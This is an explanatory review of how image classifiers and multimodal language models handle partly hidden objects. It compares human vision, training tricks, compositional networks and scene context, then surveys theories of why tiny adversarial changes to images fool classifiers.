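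In a second test, the occluders were small squares spread evenly over the picture. Squares of up to 4 pixels hurt Swin much more than people, but with squares of 8 or 16 pixels there was little difference between the two. Swin divides the picture into patches 4 pixels wide. Larger squares cover whole patches, which the network can give little weight, while smaller ones leave a mixture of animal and occluder in every patch, so there may be no clean patch to rely on.

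The colour of whatever hides the object also matters, and its effect varies between classifiers. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered half of the object in each of 80 ImageNet photographs with stripes. The stripes were black, the colour of the object or the colour of the scene. People saw a striped picture for 150 milliseconds, then an unstriped one, and had to say whether both showed the same class of object. The 165 participants included in the analysis were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Stripes of every colour clearly lowered accuracy. Among the stripe colours, only black and scene colours differed significantly from each other, and only barely.

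Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. Of the three transformers, ViT and MaxViT resembled people, though the differences were small, and Swin resembled the convolutional networks. Scene colours hinder people by making it harder to see where the object ends. Black stripes may hinder older networks more because they are the less familiar pattern, as in Jain's experiment. An occlusion test with only black masks would miss both effects.

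### What human vision seems to add

People usually perceive a partly hidden object as whole. Psychologists call this amodal completion, and it takes the brain extra time. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which brain responses specific to an object appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds later when something covered part of it. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review, describes recordings in which the visual area V2 responded to hidden objects 30 milliseconds before V1. V1 normally sends signals to V2, so this suggests that information also flows from V2 back to V1.

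Researchers test whether recognition depends on this slower processing by interrupting it. In a method called backward masking, they show a picture briefly and follow it with a pattern of visual noise, which is thought to disrupt later feedback in the brain but not the first pass of information. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) used this method with 106 volunteers, who saw objects behind occluders or through small round openings called bubbles. The noise impaired recognition more when parts of the object were hidden.

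*Beyond core object recognition* found an even sharper contrast, with noise lowering people's accuracy only for occluded objects. The noise also made those objects harder to identify from magnetic recordings of the brain between 185 and 237 milliseconds after the picture appeared. But feedback probably also helps with objects in plain view, according to evidence cited in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*.

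Tang and colleagues then added feedback to AlexNet by connecting all the features in one of its top layers to one another. This formed a Hopfield network, a type of memory that stores complete patterns. Given an incomplete pattern, the network repeatedly adjusts the values until they stop changing, ideally at the stored pattern that fits best. This improved AlexNet's recognition of partly visible objects.

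Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a similar improvement with plain masks, from 40.9% to 46.8%. They found no benefit with real objects pasted over vehicles. The memory can fill gaps in a pattern, but it cannot separate the car's features from those of a cat in front of the car.

Kang and colleagues studied a process that might solve this, which they call "explaining away". A viewer who recognises the object in front can attribute the strange features in the picture to it, and no longer needs to find one object that has them all. The team trained networks on pictures of two items of clothing or bags, one hiding 50% to 75% of the other. Explaining away emerged in networks with feedback, which named the front item before the one behind, but not in networks without feedback. A separate experiment with people gave results consistent with explaining away.

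However, a network with twelve convolutional layers and no feedback scored nearly as high as the best network with feedback. The number of successive computation steps predicted accuracy better than the number of weights did, whether the steps came from extra layers or from reusing the same ones. The brain's delay is therefore good evidence that recognizing occluded objects takes more computation, but weak evidence that machines need feedback to do it.

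### Asking language models what is hidden

Multimodal language models can already classify single occluded objects accurately, according to earlier work cited in *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025). Recent tests therefore use harder questions about the hidden part.

CAPTURe uses 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bread rolls on a tray. A black box covers some of them, and the model has to give the total as if the pattern continued behind the box. The error for each picture is

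100 × |true number − answer| / (true number + answer).

For a picture of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o answered 23, which is an error of 100 × 4/42, or 9.5%.

| | Without the box | With the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Average of four models | 21.1% | 27.4% |

On 100 of the pictures where a box hid some of the objects, people had an error of 3.8% and GPT-4o had an error of 14.1%. But GPT-4o's error was nearly as high when nothing was hidden, so most of the difference between it and people comes from poor counting. Occlusion accounts for more of Qwen2-VL's error. CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had a lower error than any of the language models even with the box in place.

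In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with fewer counting questions. They added computer-generated objects to 1,365 photographs, so they knew exactly what each object hid.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether an object is partly hidden | 50% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Choose the right description of the whole object | 25% | 51.1% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
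| Draw a conclusion that depends on the hidden part | 25% | 37.4% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| Estimate how much is hidden | 25% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

Many models tended to say that nothing was hidden when part of the object was. Average accuracy in choosing the right description, across all 22 models, fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two-fifths was. Letting three of the models reason before they answered raised their overall scores by about five points. The largest open models did no better than medium-sized ones. The human scores come from only three volunteers, but the gaps between human and model scores are too large for that to matter much.

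There are few results for newer models. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) asked models to count the cubes in towers where some cubes hide others. GPT-5.5 got 33.3% exactly right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 18.7%, while 30 people averaged 68.8% on a smaller sample. As in CAPTURe, occlusion is probably only part of the problem. Both models did even worse (28.3% and 7.3%) at counting connected groups of cells in a grid, where nothing is hidden.

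Newer models aren't always better at telling what is and isn't visible in a picture. On *VB* (2026), which tests this ability, GPT-4o scored 0.728 out of 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.727 and GPT-5 0.625. GPT-5 declined to answer 78 of the 300 main questions and GPT-4o declined 16, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

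## What helps a classifier recognise a partly hidden object?

Training on occluded images can prepare a network for both missing and misleading evidence. Other methods try to find the occluder and discount it, or use the surrounding scene to make up for what is hidden.

### Training on occluded images

The simplest remedy is to hide parts of the training images, to discourage the network from relying on a single distinctive part, such as a horse's head. Cutout covers a random area of each image with a grey box. CutMix fills the area with a piece of another training image and splits the label in proportion to area, so a picture that is 70% horse and 30% bus is labelled 0.7 "horse" and 0.3 "bus". Mixup instead blends two whole images pixel by pixel.

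Kassaw and colleagues tried CutMix and Mixup on several of the models they tested on animals and other objects from videos. The table shows the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network similar to ResNet-50. In the last three columns, more than half of the object is hidden.

| Training | Nothing hidden | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects | Real occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 26.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
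| Mixup | 79.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 48.4% | 54.5% | 48.0% |

CutMix helped a lot with zebra-print occluders, which resemble the ones it creates in training. It didn't help with real occlusion, and it lowered accuracy on objects in full view by 2.6 percentage points. The accuracy of the transformers DeiT-B and Swin changed by at most 1.3 points in either direction, both on whole objects and under heavy real occlusion. Developers of such transformers commonly use both methods already, so there may have been little left to gain.

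Pasting occluders over the object has worked better, at least for vehicles. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) took photographs of whole vehicles and added copies partly covered by white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects, which made the training set five times as large. Training ResNeXt on this larger set raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 89.0% on real photographs with 60% to 80% of the vehicle hidden. There were only 73 such photographs, so the gain is 11 pictures. On 306 photographs with 40% to 60% hidden, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 93.1%. Accuracy on whole vehicles barely changed (99.5% before and 99.6% after), so the only drawback was longer training.

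The training occluders have to be varied. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on handwritten digits with occluders only in the right half of the picture. The network correctly classified about 97% of digits when the occluder was on the right, but only 72% to 76% when it was on the left. A camera that always has the same post in view could produce training data with the same bias.

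Including whole objects in the training set also helps. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025), King, Leeds and colleagues trained YOLO, an object detector, to recognise ten grocery products in one home, many of them behind other items or in shadow. It got 51.1% of the occluded products right after training on whole products only, 70.3% after training on occluded ones only, and 79.2% after training on both. Some of the gain from combining them may come from having more pictures. The team tested only on occluded products, so the experiment doesn't show how the mixture affects accuracy on whole ones.

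### Object or occluder?

Instead of showing a network many occluders, Kortylewski's team built one that decides, for each position in the image, whether it shows the object or something in front of it. They call this a compositional network. The 2020 version works in five steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a grid, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. The compositional network compares each list with a dictionary of parts. The team made the dictionary by grouping similar lists from the training images. Nobody labelled the parts, but many groups matched recognisable ones, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus.
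3. Each class has templates that specify how likely each part is at each position. For a car seen from the side, wheels are likely at the lower left and lower right. The layout changes with the viewpoint, so every class has four templates.
4. Each position gets an object score, for how well its parts fit the template, and an occluder score, for how well they fit a general model of clutter. The team built the clutter model from photographs that contained none of the objects.
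5. The higher score counts, and the network adds up the results:

total for a template = sum over all positions of max(object score, occluder score).

The score for a class is the total for its best template, and the class with the highest score wins.

Suppose that a template for "horse" has ten positions, and that a hedge covers four of them (invented figures). Each visible part fits well and adds 1. Each hidden position shows leaves where the template expects a leg or a belly, and subtracts 3. A vague rival class fits every position slightly badly, at −0.5 each. Now add an occluder model that gives leaves a score of 0, and for simplicity gives 0 everywhere else too:

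| | "horse" | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six visible positions | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × −0.5 = −3 |
| Four hidden positions | 4 × −3 = −12 | 4 × −0.5 = −2 |
| Total without occluder model | −6 | −5 |
| Total with occluder model | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 |

The rival matches nothing in the picture, but it wins without the occluder model. Adding the model limits how much any position can count against "horse" to what an occluder would explain, so "horse" wins clearly.

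The drawback of this leniency is that it also applies to real mismatches. The score of a class that matches two positions and contradicts the other eight would rise from −22 to +2. In the 2019 version, adding the occluder model raised average accuracy on vehicles from 76.6% to 87.1%, across all types and amounts of occlusion, but lowered it from 93.6% to 92.1% on whole vehicles. An ordinary VGG-16 classified 98.6% of whole vehicles correctly. The team therefore used VGG-16's prediction whenever its top probability was above 60%, and the compositional model's otherwise. This combination scored 98.3% on whole vehicles and 89.5% on average, compared with averages of 75.6% for VGG-16 alone and 99.5% for five people.

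### Results on vehicles and on everything else

The 2020 version no longer needs a second network to classify fully visible vehicles well, because the team trained its parts and templates to separate the classes as well as describe them. The table compares it with an ordinary ResNeXt on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of vehicles and other objects. Both models trained only on fully visible objects. The occluders in the middle columns are pasted objects, and the average also includes results for boxes filled with plain white, noise or texture.

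| Model | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt | 99.7% | 94.5% | 76.7% | 55.9% | 83.4% |
| Compositional ResNeXt | 99.7% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 83.3% | 94.1% |

The compositional version makes far fewer errors on heavily occluded vehicles and is just as accurate on fully visible ones. But training on images with occluders pasted in works nearly as well. In the test on 73 real photographs, ResNeXt got 65 right after such training and the compositional version got 67. Alan Yuille, who led the research, calls such training "Better, but still not good enough" in his slides *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*. For ResNeXt on vehicles, a difference of two photographs is weak evidence for that. The compositional version has a clearer advantage in that it also got 67 right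 when its training images contained no occluders.

Vehicles are also an unusually easy case. When Kortylewski and colleagues moved to 100 ImageNet classes, the compositional network scored 16.0% with 60% to 80% of the object hidden, and a ResNeXt trained with Cutout scored 10.5%. On whole objects the ResNeXt did better, scoring 97.1% to the compositional network's 94.2%. Yuille attributes the decline with more classes to the use of four templates. This approximation suits the rigid shape of a car, but he calls it "a terrible one" for animals and boats. A cat can curl up, stretch or sit, and each pose puts its parts in different places.

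Kassaw and colleagues objected that research on occlusion had mostly compared new methods with old networks, such as AlexNet and VGG, on a few types of vehicle. By 2020, Kortylewski's team had included newer convolutional networks in its comparisons, but no transformers. On Kassaw's 23 classes, the compositional network ranked last among the 14 model versions under real occlusion. When more than half the object was hidden, it scored 32.1%, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16 and 59.4% for Swin.

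Part of this gap was there before anything was hidden, since the compositional network classified only 66.7% of whole objects correctly, against 75.5% for VGG-16. But it also kept less of its accuracy under real occlusion (48%, against 57% for VGG-16). When the occluders were pasted objects, it kept slightly more than VGG-16 (66% against 64%). So the method seems to help with the kind of occlusion its designers tested most, but this benefit didn't carry over to real scenes with many kinds of object, and a better general-purpose network helped far more.

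### Painting the occluder grey

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, also try to find the occluder, but they remove it from the picture before classification. Their method compares small pieces of a photograph with pieces from unobstructed reference photographs, one for each class. Each pixel gets a score between 0 and 1 for how unusual its surroundings are. The method then uses the scores in two ways:

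- It picks a threshold for the photograph and paints every pixel above it mid-grey. This removes the misleading texture of leaves or rubble.
- It averages the scores to estimate how much of the picture is hidden, and chooses a classifier to match.

The classifiers all started from the same vision transformer, and each was trained further on pictures with random grey areas, up to a different maximum size (10%, 20% and so on). Each did best on test pictures with occlusion close to its own maximum, so none was best for both light and heavy occlusion. Painting the occluder grey also makes the test pictures resemble the training pictures. This matters because Jain's experiment showed that a network can fail on a blank area merely because it is unfamiliar.

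The test used photographs of 196 car models, with foliage, smoke or rubble pasted over up to 90% of the picture. Gijzen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount hidden and measured the area under the curve, which is roughly an average over all levels of occlusion. OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained on pictures with pasted vegetation, and 23.7 points higher than one trained on unobstructed pictures.

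These are large gains on a difficult task, but all of the occluders were artificial, and the method gets worse at finding the occluder when most of the car is hidden. With rubble, a hidden pixel gets a higher score than a visible one 94% of the time when a fifth of the picture is hidden, but only 58% of the time when four-fifths is. Guessing would give 50%. At 58%, the method must paint over much of the car or leave much of the rubble in place.

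### Using the rest of the scene

When little of an object is visible, its surroundings can help identify it. In one of two methods King and colleagues tested, a network identifies the scene (cupboard, counter or refrigerator) and passes the image to a detector trained only on that scene. Combined with training on occluded products, this method raised accuracy from 70.3% to 85.5%.

The second method keeps a single detector and multiplies its scores by how common each product is in that scene:

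new score = detector's score × share of the scene's products that are of this kind.

In the team's data, canned soya milk makes up 20% of the products in the refrigerator and canned tomato soup 0%. In an invented example, the detector gives a half-hidden can in the refrigerator a score of 0.6 for tomato soup and 0.3 for soya milk. Multiplying each score by the product's share gives 0.6 × 0 = 0 for tomato soup and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for soya milk, so the answer changes to soya milk. This method raised accuracy from 51.1% to 57.4% for the detector trained on whole products, but only from 79.2% to 81.1% for the one trained on both kinds of picture.

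Because of the zero, the method can never recognise tomato soup in a refrigerator, even in full view with a score of 0.99. Replacing the zero with 1% would mostly fix this. A clearly visible can of soup would then score 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for soya milk, and the method would still classify the half-hidden can as soya milk. The first method has a similar weakness, since a detector trained only on refrigerators has no tomato soup in its training data.

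With both methods, a larger share of the remaining errors involved products from the same scene. Both also depend on different scenes containing different objects. In photographs of litter, plastic bags are common on pavement, vegetation and sand, and the multiplication lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 28.6%. The separate detectors still raised it to 37.9%.

Kortylewski and colleagues instead reduced the influence of the surroundings. Detectors learn that aeroplanes usually have blue sky behind them. When most of an aeroplane is hidden, a detector has to accept weaker evidence to find it, and may then report aeroplanes in empty sky. Giving the background less weight in their compositional detector helped it locate partly hidden aeroplanes more accurately. Context is therefore most useful when the object's location is already known and objects are in their usual places, as in a tidy kitchen.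 It is least reliable when an object is somewhere unusual, such as an elephant in a living room.

### The same reasoning against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible sticker or image region designed to mislead a classifier. It is also an occluder, with a position and texture chosen to do the most damage, so *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a compositional network would discount it like any other occluder. The attacks searched for effective patches by trying many and observing the classifier's output. The table shows how often these attacks changed a correct answer on PASCAL3D+ images, with patches covering up to 10% of the image in total.

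| Model | Accuracy without attack | One patch | Four patches | Eight patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16 trained on patches | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 95.7% |
| Compositional network | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 49.2% |

The compositional network resisted a single patch far better than VGG-16 did, even though it had not been trained on patches. When one attack pasted wheels onto the picture, the network treated them as occluders, presumably because they were in the wrong places. It was less resistant when the attack split the same area into more patches. The attackers also had no access to the network's weights, and an attacker with access might find patches that the network mistakes for real parts.

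Traffic signs were much harder for the compositional network. Without any attack, it got only 61.7% of German signs right, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16, because it confused speed limits that differ only in their digits. Cosgrove and colleagues raised this to 93.0% by making the parts more specific to each sign and letting an ordinary network answer when it was confident. But a single patch covering 1% of the picture then succeeded against the improved system 64.4% of the time, not far below the 79.9% success rate against VGG-16 trained on patches.

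### When the visible part fits two objects

A speed limit sign also shows the limit of every method in this section. Suppose that a sticker covers the first digit, and that only 30 and 70 signs exist in the area. What remains, a red ring and a zero, looks the same on both. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

odds of 30 to 70 = (how well 30 fits what is visible / how well 70 fits it) × (frequency of 30 / frequency of 70).

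The first ratio is 1 because both numbers fit equally well, so only the frequencies matter. If 30 signs are four times as common as 70 signs, the odds are 4 to 1 and the best guess is "30". That guess will be wrong for one such sign in five, whatever the network's design or training. The classifier should therefore give a probability of 80% to "30" and 20% to "70". If it gives 99% to "30", it is overconfident even when the sign does say 30.

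Cosgrove and colleagues suggest letting a classifier answer "uncertain" when much of the object is hidden, so that a vehicle could consult other sensors or proceed more cautiously. A compositional network already estimates which parts of the object are hidden, although it sometimes mistakes plain background for an occluder. But the amount hidden is a rough guide to uncertainty, because a sticker over one digit of a speed limit sign can be enough to obscure the limit.

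## Why can an invisible change to an image fool a classifier?

When a sticker covers part of a speed limit sign, the classifier lacks evidence and ought to be unsure. In an adversarial example nothing is hidden, yet the classifier gets it wrong, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered pictures of handwritten digits so that a neural network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

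### A change within a budget

Write x for the list of an image's pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ for a list of changes, one for each value. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and that label is correct, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives essentially this definition. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) lists the two common norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

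The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a maximum norm of 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52. A Euclidean limit of 1.52 would also let an attacker change two values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, but a maximum-norm limit of 1/255 would not. A small limit on either norm is a fair substitute for a measure of what people notice. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes changes of up to 3/255 per value as virtually imperceptible.

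The formula also assumes that the original label is still correct after the change. Researchers rarely check this for each image. They assume that a small enough change can't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, which is usually reasonable but becomes doubtful when larger changes are allowed.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the whole model can calculate, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score of a given label. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, so it is fast and exact.

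An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can try many changes and keep those that move the scores in the desired direction. The patch attacks on compositional networks worked this way.

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how attackers who can't query a model can train a substitute network for the same task and alter images until the substitute misclassifies them. The altered images often fool the original model too.

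### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with the simplest kind of classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of pixel values. Changing the pixels by δ changes the logit by the weighted sum of the changes:

change in logit = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

With a maximum-norm budget, the most effective attack raises a value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, so

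change in logit = ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each of the 150,528 values changes by 1/255, the logit rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In the example of the equestrian statue, "statue" was only 1.9 behind "horse". A rise of 5.9 would put it well ahead, unless the same change also raised "horse".

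If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel. With weights all of the same size, the typical result is

ε × m × √n = 0.01 × 388 / 255 = 0.015,

which is far too little to matter. So a classifier can be almost immune to random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses changes of exactly the same size. This also explains why noise is a poor training aid. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and these still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits.

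Neural networks aren't linear as a whole, but their designers build them largely from linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The team therefore guessed that a network would behave almost linearly near any given image, and used the gradient in place of the weights. A single step in the direction of the gradient's signs fooled many networks. An invisible change to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet classify it as a gibbon.

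### Are networks really that linear?

In the digit test, a purely linear classifier did even worse than the neural network, misclassifying 99.9% of the altered digits. This is evidence against researchers' earlier suspicion that extreme nonlinearity caused adversarial examples, perhaps together with overfitting (fitting accidental details of the training data). Quirks of individual networks don't seem to explain the errors either. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks should have cancelled such quirks, but the average still misclassified 91.1% of the digits.

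*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also tested a strongly nonlinear network, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to patterns it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. RBF networks generalise badly, so they weren't a practical replacement.

There is also evidence against the linear account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into a huge number of small regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these regions. The paper concludes that the assumption of linearity is false, which seems too strong, since neighbouring regions could have similar slopes and behave almost like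 a single one. A more serious problem is that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out.

The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to faint patterns, only how an attacker can exploit them.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

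According to Ilyas and colleagues, training produces such weights because the faint patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if label × feature is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.

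Suppose a feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can shift it by at most 0.3, it remains useful for telling them apart. If an attacker can shift it by 3, they can make it indicate the wrong animal, even though it works well on ordinary photographs. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally because it only measures how well they predict the label.

To test whether useful but non-robust features exist, the team built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

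1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new class for it. In one version of the experiment the choice is random. In another it follows a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes, say, a "frog".
3. Alter the picture slightly, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, until the network classifies it as a frog. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
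4. Store the altered picture with the label "frog", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The team repeated the experiment on a part of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
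| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% figure is the most surprising. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label every real dog a "frog" and score about 0%, and random guessing would score 10%. To beat both, the network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real frogs. The animal figures are harder to judge, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that set, so a network that favored "dog" could score well.

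In a second experiment, the team tried to remove the non-robust features instead. They took a network that was resistant to attack and recorded its embedding of each training picture. For each embedding, they then adjusted an unrelated picture until it had the same one, which should have transferred only the features that the resistant network used. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The table shows how new networks performed after ordinary training on each set.

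| Training set | Unaltered pictures | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt with the resistant network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when only the data was changed, which supports the idea that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But the resistant network scored 70.9% at ε = 0.5, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to the new network.

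Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example uses non-robust features. They cite a reply by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because the team extracted them from networks trained on labels.

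### Too few training images

Weights that respond to faint patterns could also result from coincidences in the training data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a simple case in which such coincidences are harmless unless someone attacks the classifier.

Suppose that there are two classes of image, each with 150,528 values. In the first class, every value is on average either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and the second class has the opposite pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 then swamps the pattern in any single value. (The noise level is invented.)

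A classifier can use a single labelled image as its weights. On a new image, the pattern contributes about 150,528 to the weighted sum, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 39,000, so the answer is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is 8 instead of 1. An attacker who shifts every value in the new image by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε × 8 × 150,528, so a shift of 1/8 per value is enough to cancel the pattern's contribution.

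Averaging 388 labelled images reduces the noise in the weights to 10/√388, or about 0.5. The average weight is then close to 1, and the attacker must shift each value by nearly 1, eight times as much as before. The extra images greatly improve robustness but hardly affect ordinary accuracy, which was already excellent.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this type of problem, robustness to a fixed budget multiplies the number of training images needed by roughly the square root of the number of values in each image, whatever the learning method. For 150,528 values, the square root is about 388. They also found signs of a shortage of training images in practice. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified nearly all of them, but only 47% of new attacked pictures, compared with about 87% of new unaltered ones.

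On handwritten digits, the same training gave about 90% accuracy under attack. According to the paper, this is because the images are nearly pure black and white, so a network can erase small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of image.

This account does not easily explain the result from the relabelled training set. If attacks exploited only accidental noise in the weights, the altered dog images would contain no information about real frogs, and a new network could not have learned from them. More data may not always help. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that it can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models.

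### Short distances in many dimensions

According to another group of theories, almost every image is close to an error simply because images have so many dimensions. The standard illustration is a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/388, or 0.0026.

Suppose a classifier is wrong only about the 1% of points with the largest first coordinate. That region begins where the first coordinate is about 2.33 × 0.0026 = 0.006. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is about 0.006 away from an error, although two random points are about 1.4 apart. Any other region of the same size is at least as close to most points, so even a classifier with 99% accuracy on such a sphere has errors within a tiny distance of nearly every point.

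However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that real image classes are concentrated in small regions, not spread evenly over a sphere as these proofs assume. It still found that higher resolution made attacks easier to conceal. In one set of images, the average squared change per value needed to alter the label fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.00004 at 400. The Euclidean norm of the whole change rose by about 60%, but the attack could spread it over 39 times as many pixels. The linear argument predicts much the same, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

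Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for errors close to correctly classified images without adding artificial noise. They trained networks on half a million computer-generated pictures of objects, then searched for small movements of the virtual camera that changed the answer. They found one in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. They see this as support for the geometric theory. But the networks misclassified between 18% and 42% of randomly chosen views, so it isn't surprising that many correct views had a wrong one nearby.

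A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues replaced pictures with points from two clearly separate regions. Networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors near every correctly classified point, unless the training set was enormous. Robustness required almost 100 times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points weren't enough.

The team then retrained a robust 20-dimensional network, changing one thing at a time. The attack succeeded for only 8% of points when the network was retrained on newly drawn data, but for 99% when it was retrained from new random starting weights. The geometry and the amount of data were the same both times, so neither can fully explain why one network is vulnerable and another isn't.

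### How the explanations fit together

These theories are less opposed than their proponents sometimes suggest, because they explain different parts of the problem. The linear argument explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one if a network has suitable weights. The theories about features and data attribute those weights either to real but faint regularities or to accidents in a limited training set. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network forced to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it would need more images.

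The relabelled training set is the best evidence that real regularities are involved, and Nakkiran's examples show that these regularities aren't the only cause. How much each cause contributes in a modern network is still unknown. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* leaves open whether the vulnerability comes mainly from geometry, from the structure of real data or from neural networks themselves. Researchers continue to propose new causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

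### Why one image fools several models

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Szegedy and colleagues, the first researchers to describe adversarial examples in neural networks, noticed that an image altered to fool one network usually fooled others too. This happened even when the networks had different designs or had trained on entirely separate data. An attacker can therefore fool a network without any access to it.

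Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier, so the same change pushes them all in the same direction. Transfer would be hard to explain if every network had its own random flaws. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The neural network and the RBF network did so only 54.3% of the time, as one would expect if linear behaviour were a major cause of transfer.

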